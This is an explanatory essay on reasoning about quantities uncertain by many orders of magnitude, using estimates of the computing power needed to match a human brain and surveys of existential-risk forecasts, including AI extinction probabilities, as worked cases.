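# How to reason about a quantity that is uncertain by many orders of magnitude

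## Why a quantity spanning many orders of magnitude is hard to reason about

An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so a range from 1 to a billion spans nine orders of magnitude. Most quantities people plan around are far less uncertain than that. A builder may misjudge the cost of a house by half, or at worst by a factor of two or three. But a few quantities that matter to large decisions are so uncertain that the highest value that fits the evidence is thousands, millions or even billions of times the lowest, and people have to decide before they can measure them. Making a best guess and adding a margin, which works for the house, can then go badly wrong. Better methods come from statistics, risk analysis, forecasting and decision theory, but the people who use them disagree about which to trust.

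The computing power needed to match a human brain is one such quantity. In *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain*, Joseph Carlsmith (2020) thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s (arithmetic operations per second) would be enough, but gave a chance of less than 10% that over a million times as much would be needed.

Another example is the growth of algorithmic efficiency, meaning how little computation a method needs to reach a given level of performance. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an improvement of two to six times a year for AI. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* collects the published estimates, whose error bars run from about 1.1 to 300 times a year. Over five years, the lowest rate compounds to a factor of 1.6 and the highest to about two trillion.

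The probability of a global catastrophe may be the hardest of these quantities to reason about. *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, by the blogger titotal, reports AI experts' estimates of the chance of human extinction within about five years, which ranged from 1 in 100 billion to 1 in 10.

### Scales, parameters and averages

On an ordinary scale, equal distances represent equal differences, so 2,000 is halfway between 1,000 and 3,000. On a logarithmic scale they represent equal ratios, so 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 are evenly spaced. A number's position on that scale is its logarithm, the power to which 10 is raised to give the number. The logarithm of 1,000 is 3, and the logarithm of 1 in 100 is −2.

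People mix up linear and logarithmic scales. On a linear number line from one thousand to one billion, one million belongs about a thousandth of the way along, but in experiments close to half of American adults put it roughly in the middle, where it would belong on a logarithmic scale. This error may depend on the task. *Real-world estimation taps into basic numeric abilities* reports that people were just as accurate with millions as with thousands on a line that stopped at 100 million, and suggests that they may have mentally crossed out the zeros.

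A parameter is a fixed but unknown number that a model needs as an input. The brain's requirement is a parameter. It might be 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, and whatever it is, it does not change from one day to the next. Uncertainty about it comes from ignorance, and risk analysts call this epistemic uncertainty. Uncertainty about a coin toss comes from chance, and they call this aleatory uncertainty. The National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023) uses the example of a detector that sometimes gives false alarms. The false alarm rate may be unknown, and testing can help with that. But even an operator who knows the rate exactly cannot tell whether a false alarm will come today. If ignorance makes a decision hard, waiting for more research may be worthwhile, though the National Academies warn that research can also widen the uncertainty by turning up new sources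 of it. If chance makes the decision hard, the main remedy is a better detector.

The distinction also affects the total risk when someone repeats an activity. Suppose one operator knows that an activity ends in disaster once in 10,000 runs. Another thinks the activity is equally likely to be perfectly safe or to end in disaster once in 5,000 runs. Both face a 1 in 10,000 chance of disaster on a single run. Over 10,000 runs, the first operator has a 63% chance of at least one disaster and the second has a 43% chance, because there is an even chance that the second operator's activity is perfectly safe.

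A point estimate replaces a whole range with a single best guess. In *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018) object that using one implies complete certainty, and they illustrate the problem with a toy calculation. It multiplies nine factors to get the chance that intelligent life arises around a given star, and assumes we know only that each factor lies between 0 and 0.2, with every value equally likely.

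The obvious point estimate for each of the nine factors is 0.1, which makes their product one in a billion. A galaxy of 100 billion stars should then hold about 100 inhabited ones, and the chance that it holds none is about 4 in 10⁴⁴. When Sandberg and colleagues instead repeatedly drew each factor at random from its range, the galaxy came out empty 21% of the time. Both methods give an average of 100 inhabited stars, but the point estimates understate the chance of an empty galaxy by more than 42 orders of magnitude.

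Instead of a point estimate, one can use a probability distribution over the possible values. A prior is the distribution someone assigns to a parameter before considering the evidence at hand. Suppose a parameter could be 1, 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000, with a prior probability of 20% for each. The median, the value with as much probability above it as below, is 100. The expected value (or mean), the average of all possible values weighted by their probabilities, is 2,222. The largest value contributes 2,000 of that. If new evidence rules out 10,000 and leaves the other four values equally likely, the expected value drops to 278, an eighth of what it was.

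When a quantity's plausible range is wide, its median and mean can be orders of magnitude apart, so a "best guess" is ambiguous unless the writer specifies which one it is. With a narrow range, the two are usually close enough that the distinction doesn't matter. When Sandberg and colleagues recombined earlier writers' published guesses about the number of detectable civilizations in the galaxy, the median was 100 and the mean was 53 million.

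### Two invented examples

People dispute the evidence in real cases, so it helps to consider two artificial ones in which the only difficulty is the width of the range.

**Example A.** A project has failed so far only because it lacked enough computation. It needs between 1 and 10¹⁰ times the amount already tried. The amount available grows tenfold a year. When will the project succeed?

The range spans ten orders of magnitude, and growth covers one of them each year. At the bottom of the range the project is about to succeed, and at the top it succeeds in ten years. Tenfold yearly growth is realistic for AI. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) multiplies yearly gains of 1.5 times from better hardware, 2.5 times from higher spending and 3 times from better algorithms, and rounds the result down to tenfold. This rate applies to effective compute, which is physical computation multiplied by the gain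 from better algorithms since a reference year.

**Example B.** An activity has somewhere between a 1 in 100 million and a 1 in 100 chance of causing a disaster. A precaution that would remove the risk costs one ten-thousandth of the value of what the disaster would destroy. Should the operator buy it?

An operator can spend $1 million on a precaution against a disaster that would destroy $10 billion. To minimize average cost, the operator should buy it if the chance of disaster exceeds 1 in 10,000, because the expected loss is then more than $1 million. The range for that chance runs from far below this threshold to far above it.

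Richard Feynman's *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the official report on the Challenger accident, describes estimates of the chance of losing a space shuttle that ranged from roughly 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. Working engineers gave the high figures and management gave the low ones. Feynman pointed out that at 1 in 100,000, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one. If someone had offered a precaution on the terms of Example B, it would have been worth buying at the engineers' figure but not at the managers'.

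### Why taking the middle fails

The middle of a range, which people naturally take as their estimate, depends on the scale. In Example B, the middle is 1 in 200 on an ordinary scale and 1 in 100,000 on a logarithmic one, and these fall on opposite sides of the threshold.

A third candidate for the midpoint comes from stating the risk as "1 in N", as people often do with small risks. In Example B, N lies between 100 and 100 million, so its ordinary midpoint is about 50 million. If two analysts take the ordinary average of the same two bounds, but one averages the probabilities and the other averages N, their answers differ by a factor of 250,000.

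| What the operator takes the middle of | Chance of disaster | Expected loss, if the disaster destroys $10 billion | Buy the $1 million precaution? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The probability, on an ordinary scale | 1 in 200 | $50 million | Yes |
| The probability, on a logarithmic scale | 1 in 100,000 | $100,000 | No |
| N in "1 in N", on an ordinary scale | 1 in 50 million | $200 | No |

Example A has the same problem. The ordinary midpoint of its range is about 5 billion times the computation already tried, which the project reaches after 9.7 years. The logarithmic midpoint is 100,000 times the computation already tried, which the project reaches after five years.

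The logarithmic midpoint has the advantage of being 1 in 100,000 whether the operator works with probabilities or with odds, but it is not necessarily the right number to act on. It is at best a median, and the value of the precaution depends on the expected chance of disaster. The top of the range can dominate that expected chance, just as 10,000 dominated the five-value example above.

### Three ways to respond

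One response is to replace the midpoint with a full distribution, usually the log-uniform prior, which gives every order of magnitude between two bounds the same probability. On a range from 1 to 1,000, it puts a third of the probability above 100. A uniform prior treats every value in the range as equally likely, which may look more neutral, but it puts 90% of the probability above 100. *Fermi's paradox, extraterrestrial life and the future of humanity* (2015) argues that, for parameters that might be very small, a uniform prior is no more objective than other assumptions and arguably gives tiny values too little weight. The log-uniform prior is appealing because two bounds are enough to produce a definite answer to almost any question, including when Example A's project will probably succeed and whether Example B's precaution is worth buying.

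Sensitivity analysis measures how much a model's output changes when its inputs change, and sometimes it shows that a large uncertainty doesn't affect the conclusion. *Measured from the feed* (2026), which models the carbon emissions of AI-generated video, varied the yearly rate at which the software becomes more efficient. Projected emissions for 2030 differed by a factor of four across the rates tested. But keeping emissions at their 2026 level would have required an improvement of roughly 75% every year, and none of the tested rates came near that. So the conclusion that emissions will grow did not depend on knowing the rate. In Example B, the conclusion does depend on the uncertain quantity, because its range extends to both sides of the threshold. There the analysis can tell the operator to investigate whether the chance is above or below 1 in 10,000, but answering that question requires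 other evidence.

Another response is to refuse to quantify. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, a 2024 essay, argues that forecasts of human extinction from AI are little more than guesses, and that stating them as numbers gives them unearned authority. The essay objects to their use in public policy, because a government that restricts what people may do owes them a justification they can examine. It does not object to such forecasts in academic work or private decisions.

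People still disagree about whether to put numbers on such uncertain quantities. In October 2026, after a safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic had put the chance that AI kills everyone above 10%, the economics writer Tim Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, asked "why not just make up a number" and call it P(doom), shorthand for the probability of doom. Refusing to give a number is meant to avoid false precision, but the operator in Example B still has to buy the precaution or go without it, and needs some other reason for the choice.

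The log-uniform prior, and usually sensitivity analysis as well, needs a lowest and a highest value. Examples A and B supply them, but in practice someone has to find them, which is harder for some quantities than others. titotal compares the population of Tanzania with the probability that bioterrorism wipes out humanity by 2050. Someone who has never looked up Tanzania's population still knows that the largest countries have around a billion people, and would probably have heard if Tanzania were a microstate of under 10,000. That leaves a range of about five orders of magnitude. The bioterrorism probability has no such floor, so a guess that is too high or too low can be off by almost any factor.

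## Setting the bounds, with brain compute as the case

Nobody can look up the computing power needed to match a brain, but several kinds of evidence bear on it, so it is a good case for practising how to set lower and upper bounds. It helps to first define exactly what the number measures, then find methods that could fail independently of each other, then ask whether each one gives a lower bound, an upper bound or only a best guess, and combine the results last. Combining them too early can mean averaging the answers to different questions.

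The main source here is Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), the full version of the estimate mentioned earlier. Carlsmith, who trained in philosophy, consulted more than 30 experts and tried four methods.

### What the number measures

Carlsmith asks how many FLOP/s would be enough for a computer to do any cognitive task that a human brain can do, given the right software. He doesn't ask how many FLOP/s the brain performs, because the brain does not work by doing arithmetic on stored numbers and so that question has no obvious meaning. One such task is to read a description of a complex software problem and, within an hour, write code that solves it. Only the inputs and outputs count, so the computer doesn't have to work like a brain or be conscious. Carlsmith also assumes that the computer has enough memory and can move data around fast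 enough, so a real machine with the right number of FLOP/s could still fail if it lacked either.

Studying the brain can show that some amount of computation is enough for these tasks, which puts an upper bound on the minimum needed. Carlsmith compares the problem to building a brick bridge when you know of only one existing bridge. If that bridge contains 100,000 bricks, then 100,000 are enough, but a better designer might need far fewer. None of the four methods gives a lower bound, because that would have to come from a theory of the most efficient possible way to do these tasks, and nobody has one.

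### Counting the signals between neurons

Carlsmith trusts the mechanistic method most. It estimates the computation needed to model the brain's parts in enough detail to reproduce what the brain can do. Neurons send each other electrical pulses, called spikes, across junctions called synapses. Carlsmith reasons that a process inside a cell can affect performance only if it changes the signals the cell sends to other cells, so a model can leave out or summarize much of the biology.

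The basic estimate is a multiplication:

- The brain has between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵ synapses.
- A spike arrives at each synapse between 0.1 and 1 times a second on average. That makes 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ arrivals a second.
- Each arrival takes between 1 and 100 FLOP to model. One is enough if a spike simply adds a fixed amount to the receiving neuron's voltage. A hundred leaves room for effects that change over time, and a similar allowance covers several models of learning.
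- The total is 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

The widths of the ranges add up on a logarithmic scale. The synapse count contributes one order of magnitude of uncertainty, the firing rate one, and the computation per spike two, for a total of four. Modelling whether each neuron fires also gives a range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, based on 10¹¹ neurons at 100 to 1,000,000 FLOP/s each.

Evidence of a different kind can sometimes narrow the range for one of the inputs, such as how often neurons fire. Spikes use energy, and according to one study that Carlsmith cites, an average of even 1.8 spikes a second would take more energy than the whole brain normally uses. Many earlier estimates assumed much higher rates, in some cases 100 spikes a second.

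The result is a best guess rather than a true upper bound, because nobody has shown that a model this simple can do what a brain does. A model that updates every synapse each millisecond, whether or not a spike arrives, needs 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ FLOP/s even at one FLOP per update. One research group needed a large artificial neural network to imitate a detailed model of a single neuron, and running one such network for every neuron in the brain would take about 10²¹ FLOP/s. But neurons are noisy and often redundant, so modelling each one may take more compute than necessary. Carlsmith finds the reasons for a lower estimate more persuasive than those for a higher one.

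Carlsmith also tries the method on a V100 graphics chip, whose capacity is known. The chip has about 2 × 10¹⁰ transistors and ticks about 10⁹ times a second. An investigator who didn't understand it might assume one FLOP per transistor per tick and estimate 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s. The chip performs about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, so the estimate is about 200,000 times too high. Counting parts overestimates capacity when each useful operation takes many parts working together.

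### Scaling up from one part of the brain

The functional method takes a part of the brain whose job a computer can already do, and scales up the compute required to the whole brain. The roboticist Hans Moravec applied it to the retina, the layer of tissue at the back of the eye that does the first processing of an image. He allowed for a million output fibres, ten detections of edges or motion a second for each, and 100 calculations per detection, or 10⁹ calculations a second. The whole brain is 1,000 to 1,000,000 times as large as the retina, depending on whether the comparison uses neurons, synapses, mass, volume or energy use, which gives 10¹² to 10¹⁵ calculations a second for the brain.

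But the retina does more than detect edges and motion. Neural networks that predict its output suggest 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s for the retina alone and 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ for the brain. So brain estimates based on the retina span eight orders of magnitude, partly because people disagree about what the retina does.

Carlsmith also scales up from the visual cortex, using an image classifier that needs 10⁹ FLOP per image. People can recognize about ten images a second, a rate at which the classifier needs 10¹⁰ FLOP/s. For a middle estimate, Carlsmith supposes that fully matching human performance would take 100 times as much, or 10¹² FLOP/s, and that the task uses 1% of the visual cortex's capacity, or 0.01% to 0.1% of the brain's. Dividing 10¹² by those fractions of the brain gives 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ FLOP/s for the whole brain. Other assumptions widen the range to between 10¹³ and 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

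Carlsmith calls these inputs "very made-up". A more serious worry is that some of them may not have a true value at all. Carlsmith compares this to asking what fraction of a horse's legs a wheelbarrow automates. Even a lower bound as loose as "at least a millionth" may not mean anything. For these reasons Carlsmith treats the functional estimates only as weak evidence about whether 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ is too low.

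### Limits from energy and communication

Of the four methods, only the limit method is meant to give an upper bound directly. Under Landauer's principle, a law of physics, erasing one bit of information releases at least about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at body temperature. The brain runs on about 20 watts, so it can erase at most 7 × 10²¹ bits a second. If replacing the work that goes with erasing one bit never takes more than one FLOP, 7 × 10²¹ FLOP/s must be enough to match the brain.

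The physics is well established, but the assumption that computing requires erasing bits is not. In theory, a computer can carry out long calculations while erasing almost nothing. Carlsmith accepts the ceiling anyway, mainly because several experts were confident of it and because the brain seems far less efficient than that. A typical spike in the cortex releases more than ten billion times the minimum energy for erasing a bit. This is a good argument, but it depends on biology, so the ceiling is less firm than a law of physics.

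The communication method compares how fast brains and computers move information. On one rough estimate, a V100 chip moves information 10 to 300 times as fast as a brain, which might mean that the brain's computing power is no greater than the chip's 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. But matching the brain's memory might take 3,000 to 30,000 of these chips, which together would perform 3 × 10¹⁷ to 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* applies the ratio of communication to computation in eight supercomputers to the brain and gets roughly 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. All of these estimates assume that evolution struck about the same balance as computer engineers, and Carlsmith gives the method little weight.

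### Combining the estimates

| Method | Range (FLOP/s) | Assumption it rests on | What it gives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanistic | 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ | Fairly simple models of signals between cells capture what matters | Best guess |
| Functional, from the retina | 10¹² to 10²⁰ | The rest of the brain resembles the retina | Best guess |
| Functional, from the visual cortex | 10¹³ to 3 × 10¹⁷ | An image classifier does a known share of the cortex's work | Best guess |
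| Limit | At most 7 × 10²¹ | One FLOP can replace the work behind each erased bit | Upper bound, though not airtight |
| Communication | Up to 10¹⁴, or 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ | Brains balance communication and computation as computers do | Best guess |

If several upper bounds are all sound, only the lowest one matters, whereas best guesses have to be weighed against each other. Agreement between two best guesses is informative only if they could easily have disagreed.

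Carlsmith weighs them by judgement, not by formula, to reach the two figures quoted earlier. He concludes that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is probably enough and that the requirement is unlikely to exceed 10²¹ FLOP/s. The shape of the probability distribution over the six orders of magnitude in between is a separate choice.

### Matching a brain, copying one and training one

AI Impacts lists published estimates of brain compute that range from 10¹² to 10²⁸ FLOP/s, or sixteen orders of magnitude, though it says some of the estimates don't look credible. Much of this spread comes from people answering different questions.

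Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, asked what it would take to copy the workings of a human brain in software. The answer depends on how much detail the copy includes. AI Impacts reports their figures for the three levels that participants at a workshop found most plausible:

| Level of detail | What the software copies | FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|
| Spiking neural network | Neurons, their connections and their spikes | 10¹⁸ |
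| Electrophysiology | The electrical behaviour of the cells in more detail | 10²² |
| Metabolome | The chemistry inside the cells as well | 10²⁵ |

At the far extreme, copying the random behaviour of single molecules would take 10⁴³.

These figures don't conflict with Carlsmith's, because emulating a brain can take far more compute than matching its performance. A drug researcher might need to simulate the brain's chemistry to see what a new compound does, even if a far simpler program could write software as well as a person. Carlsmith's mechanistic range for matching performance spans four orders of magnitude, and the three emulation figures span seven. Someone who merged them into one range for "brain compute" would get a span of twelve orders of magnitude, from 10¹³ to 10²⁵, and no amount of neuroscience would narrow it, because the two ends are estimates of different quantities.

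Even the simplest of the three emulations takes 1,000 times as much computation as Carlsmith's central figure. Much of that gap may come from what each estimate counts. Sandberg and Bostrom count an update for every synapse at every time step, so 10¹⁵ synapses and a thousand steps a second give 10¹⁸ updates a second. Carlsmith counts only the spikes that arrive at synapses, at most 10¹⁵ a second.

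Running a system is also different from training it, which is how a machine learning system acquires its abilities. FLOP/s measure the speed needed to run a system, while the compute needed to train it is a total number of FLOP. In Carlsmith's example, an image classifier called ResNet-152 uses about 10¹⁰ FLOP to classify one image but took about 10¹⁹ to train, a billion times as much. So a 10¹⁵ FLOP/s computer might be able to run a system as capable as a brain if somebody supplied the software, but still be much too slow to produce that software. Forecasters who use brain compute to predict when advanced AI will arrive therefore need to estimate training compute too.

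Brain emulations similarly require extra computation, because researchers must first fit them to experimental data. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025) warns that this fitting can take a lot of computation, but its own estimates cover only running the emulation.

### Has the range narrowed?

Some stated ranges have narrowed since 2020, but the evidence behind them has not improved to match. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) simply adopts Carlsmith's 10¹⁵. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) uses 10¹⁶, based on reviews that count synaptic events as FLOPs, and allows one order of magnitude either way. It says the literature spans 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁷ but acknowledges that the question has "no canonical answer".

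That span leaves out the lower half of Carlsmith's mechanistic range, most of the range that AI Impacts collected, and the top of an estimate published nine months earlier. *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (2025) put the requirement at 8.6 × 10¹⁶ to 1.7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. It multiplied about 86 billion neurons by 1,000 to 10,000 operations each, and by a neuron's maximum firing rate of 1,000 to 2,000 times a second. With an average of one spike a second, the top of Carlsmith's range for average firing rates, the same multiplication gives only about 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵. The disagreement is mostly about whether to budget for neurons' maximum firing rate or their average rate.

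The range for emulation has not narrowed. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* still cites the range in Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap, which covers fifteen orders of magnitude, from 10¹⁵ to 10³⁰. It adds that more complex models of neurons or synapses would raise its own estimates in proportion.

### Signs that a range is too narrow

Someone who states many 90% ranges is overconfident if the truth falls outside more than a tenth of them. We can't score estimates of brain compute this way yet because nobody knows the true value, but we can look at how people arrived at their ranges.

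One warning sign is agreement between estimates that share an assumption. Carlsmith lists nine estimates, published between 1989 and 2017, that all multiply a synapse count by a firing rate and differ mainly in the numbers they use. If the approach is wrong, all nine are wrong, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than to nine. The same goes for papers that borrow their figure from Carlsmith.

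Another is a range built outwards from a best guess. Carlsmith acknowledges building the mechanistic range this way, starting with one FLOP per spike at each synapse and adding a cushion of 10 to 100 times for complications. The estimates for synapses, firing decisions and learning all top out at 10¹⁷ because of this method, so their agreement isn't reassuring.

*GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, starts from Carlsmith's 10¹⁵ FLOP/s to estimate how much computation AI would need for the hardest human tasks. It raises that figure by one to two orders of magnitude because the brain is so efficient, then allows two orders either side, which gives a range of about 3 × 10¹⁴ to 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. Carlsmith thought there was up to a 10% chance that the requirement exceeds 10²¹ FLOP/s, which is some 300 times the top of this range.

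The safer approach is to start from extreme values and move inwards only when evidence rules a value out. For brain compute, the energy argument is a fairly good reason to reject anything above 10²², but no argument of similar strength lowers the upper bound from there to 10¹⁷. Being unable to rule out a large requirement is a reason to keep it within the bounds, though, as Carlsmith rightly says, that doesn't make it the best guess.

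It also helps to try the method where the answer is known. Counting transistors overestimated the V100 chip's computing power by more than five orders of magnitude, more than the width of the whole mechanistic range. Another test is the worm *C. elegans*, which has only 302 neurons. Scientists have had a map of their connections since 1986, but Carlsmith reported in 2020 that nobody had built a simulation that behaves like the real worm across a wide range of situations. If researchers can't yet model 302 neurons, they should be modest about how well they can bound the requirements of 100 billion.

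Finally, the choice of experts matters. Carlsmith did not interview a representative sample, and suspects that the selection favoured people who think the brain needs less computation. Several of the experts said that opinions on the subject, sometimes including their own, come partly from gut feeling, training or wanting their research to be tractable.

Bounds that are too tight can reverse a decision. Suppose the operator in Example B takes the logarithmic midpoint, a 1 in 100,000 chance of disaster, as a best guess and allows one order of magnitude either way. The range now runs from 1 in a million to 1 in 10,000. No value in it exceeds the 1 in 10,000 threshold, so the $1 million precaution seems not worth buying. But the original range went up to 1 in 100, where the expected loss is $100 million, and the operator has no evidence against that value.

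## Asking people for the probability of a catastrophe

Carlsmith could bound the brain's requirement with cell counts and physics. Anyone estimating the chance of a global catastrophe has much less to work with, even where the data are unusually good. titotal gives the example of terrorism, where researchers have catalogued the deaths in more than 13,000 attacks over 50 years and deadlier attacks are rarer in a regular pattern. Extending that pattern to an attack that kills everyone gives a 3 in a billion chance of extinction over the next 50 years. But the pattern covers only three orders of magnitude, and the extension adds another seven. If the true curve bends down very slightly, this estimate is at least 1,000 times too high. Nobody can tell from the data whether it bends, so someone has to judge.

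Other methods have the same problem. *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards* surveys techniques ranging from opinion polls to fault trees, which map the combinations of failures that could cause a disaster. A fault tree needs a probability for each failure, and for events that have never happened, those probabilities come from asking people.

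### The 2022 tournament

The largest systematic attempt to ask people for the probability of a catastrophe is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. According to *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)* (Morris, 2023), the participants were 80 experts on various global risks and 89 superforecasters, people with a measured record of very accurate forecasts on short-term questions.

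An ordinary forecasting tournament pays people whose predictions come true. This works badly for catastrophes because feedback on accuracy is slow and nobody could collect a prize for correctly predicting extinction (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022, *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*). So the organisers also rewarded participants for writing persuasive explanations and for predicting other participants' answers.

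The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* introduced the results. The medians for 2100 were:

| Outcome by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| At least 10% of humanity dies within five years | 9% | 20% |
| Human extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% |

The exact wording of the outcomes matters. The tournament counted humanity as extinct if fewer than 5,000 people remained, which would mean the death of 99.9999% of the population. Vasco Grilo, commenting on the post by Morris, suspects that many forecasters were thinking of the loss of 99% to 99.99%, which is far more likely. The 10% threshold covers a wide range of outcomes, from 800 million deaths to eight billion. *The Probability Conflation* (2023) makes the general point that the probability of passing a threshold can be a poor guide to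 the average loss beyond it.

About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Many members of that movement consider extinction risk a priority, so some of the gap between the two groups' estimates may reflect who chose to study these risks.

### What months of debate changed

*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that after four months neither side had materially changed the other's views. The organisers had expected the debate to bring the two sides closer together.

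The medians also hide most of the disagreement. titotal plotted the individual answers on extinction from AI by 2100 on a logarithmic scale, and the highest superforecaster estimate was about 100 billion times the lowest nonzero one. Apart from two outliers, the 29 AI experts were spread fairly evenly between 1 in 1,000 and near certainty. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions made in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compares the 5th and 95th percentiles of the nonzero answers across the whole tournament. These differ by a factor of 66,500 to 489,000, depending on the category of risk, so a few extreme answers don't account for the spread.

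The medians for AI were furthest apart on the nearest date:

| Extinction from AI by | Superforecasters | AI experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 5,000 | 200 |
| 2050 | 1 in 3,300 | 1 in 90 | 37 |
| 2100 | 1 in 260 | 1 in 33 | 8 |

In an interview, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), the institute's research director describes a follow-up project with a similar result. It brought together 22 people, some worried about AI and some sceptical. The worried group put the risk by 2100 at 25% and the sceptics put it at 0.1%, a 250-fold difference. After 50 to 100 hours of work each, they understood each other's arguments well but had barely converged. When the question covered the next 1,000 years and a wider set of AI disasters, the worried group said 40% and the sceptics said 30%. Much of their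 disagreement seems to be about when an AI disaster might happen.

Waiting a few years may not settle the disagreement either. The participants looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and would change their forecasts for 2100. They expected the best of these questions to narrow the 25-point gap by only about one percentage point.

Track records so far give little reason to trust one group's forecasts of catastrophe over another's. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scored forecasts on 38 of the tournament's short-term questions that had resolved by mid-2025, and found superforecasters and experts about equally accurate. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* adds that accuracy on these questions did not correlate with beliefs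 about existential risk. Pooled forecasts were much more accurate than the typical individual's, but no more accurate than extending past trends.

Newer estimates are no closer together. Superforecasters polled in 2025 gave a median P(doom) of 0.15% by 2100, lower than the tournament's figure for AI extinction, even though ChatGPT had been released between the two. At Harvard in March 2026, 89 people filled in the same survey before and after a talk and discussion about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Their median probability that unimpeded AI development would lead to extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50% to 70%. These people had chosen to attend and were answering a different question from the superforecasters, so the nearly 500-fold gap between 0.15% and 70% is not a clean measure of disagreement. Still, their median rose 20 percentage points after one event,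 whereas months of structured argument between opponents had changed almost nobody's estimate.

### Percentages or odds

How a question is asked can matter more than who answers it. Alongside the tournament, the institute surveyed 912 college graduates. When asked for a percentage, they gave median answers of 5% for human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI.

In a follow-up survey, people from the same sample had to fill in the X in "a 1-in-X chance". The institute first gave them ten probabilities for comparison, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning at some point in life (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). This time the median was 1 in 15 million for human extinction and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI. (People sometimes quote the drop as 5% to 1 in 30 million, as titotal does, but that compares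 extinction from any cause with extinction from AI.)

The median estimate for extinction fell by a factor of 750,000. If there was a correct answer given what was known at the time, at least one of the two medians must be wrong by a factor of more than 800, the square root of 750,000. The difference between them would change the decision in Example B, because 5% is far above the 1 in 10,000 threshold for buying the precaution and 1 in 15 million is far below it.

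titotal blames anchoring, the tendency of a guess to drift towards whatever number is already in mind. "1 in X" brings lotteries to mind, and the example about lightning pushes the same way. But percentages can anchor people too, since the ones we meet in daily life are nearly all between 1 and 100. A wish to sound humble may also raise the answers. titotal imagines a man who knows nothing about supervolcanoes and feels that it would be overconfident to be 99% sure that Yellowstone won't have a giant eruption in the next 50 years. He says 5%. The best scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000, so his modesty has made him wrong by a factor of 700.

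The experiment changed both the format and the examples, so we can't tell how much each contributed. It also tested only members of the public. Experts have usually thought about the question before, and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities, so both are probably harder to sway. Some superforecasters typed percentages with a long row of zeros, so the format didn't prevent them from giving tiny answers.

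Even if experts are harder to sway than the public, the wording could still change their answers a lot. If the change of wording moved AI experts by half as many orders of magnitude as it moved the public, their 3% would become about 1 in 29,000. A survey could test this by splitting a group of experts at random, asking half of them for percentages and half for odds, and showing the list of rare events to some people in each half.

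### Telling small probabilities apart

There is some evidence that people can judge small probabilities well, from research on whether governments should use numbers to describe uncertainty. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion in 1961, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately put the chance of success at about 30%. But they told President Kennedy in writing that the plan had "a fair chance", and he took that as encouragement.

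In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018) used 888,328 forecasts about world politics to test how much accuracy forecasters lose by being vague. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and what happened, counting an event as 1 if it occurs and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. They then rounded each forecast to the middle of one of seven equal categories, which is roughly what an analyst does by writing "very unlikely" instead of a number, and scored it again.

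Rounding hurt superforecasters' scores most at the extremes. Their scores on forecasts between 0% and 14% got worse by 86% on average, compared with 2% for forecasts near even chances. Friedman concluded in the Early Warning Project's *When It Comes to Forecasting, Put a Number On It* that forecasters "achieved their highest returns to precision when describing very small probabilities".

"Very small" here means something like 2% as opposed to 5%, which is Friedman's example. Across all forecasters, rounding the lowest forecasts slightly improved the median score. In an earlier draft, *The Value of Precision in Geopolitical Forecasting*, Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2015) also tried a narrower bottom category that stopped at 5%. Rounding within it did no harm and improved many of the estimates, because it corrected some overconfidence. So the evidence for making fine distinctions is weaker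 at the small probabilities relevant to catastrophes.

The 86% also sounds more dramatic than it is, because it is a proportion of a very small error. A forecaster who gives a 1% chance to something that doesn't happen gets a Brier score of 0.0001. Rounding the forecast to 7% raises that to about 0.005, which is about fifty times worse but still excellent. The Brier score barely distinguishes between probabilities as small as those of catastrophes. If the event doesn't happen, forecasts of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in a million get scores that differ by only about one millionth.

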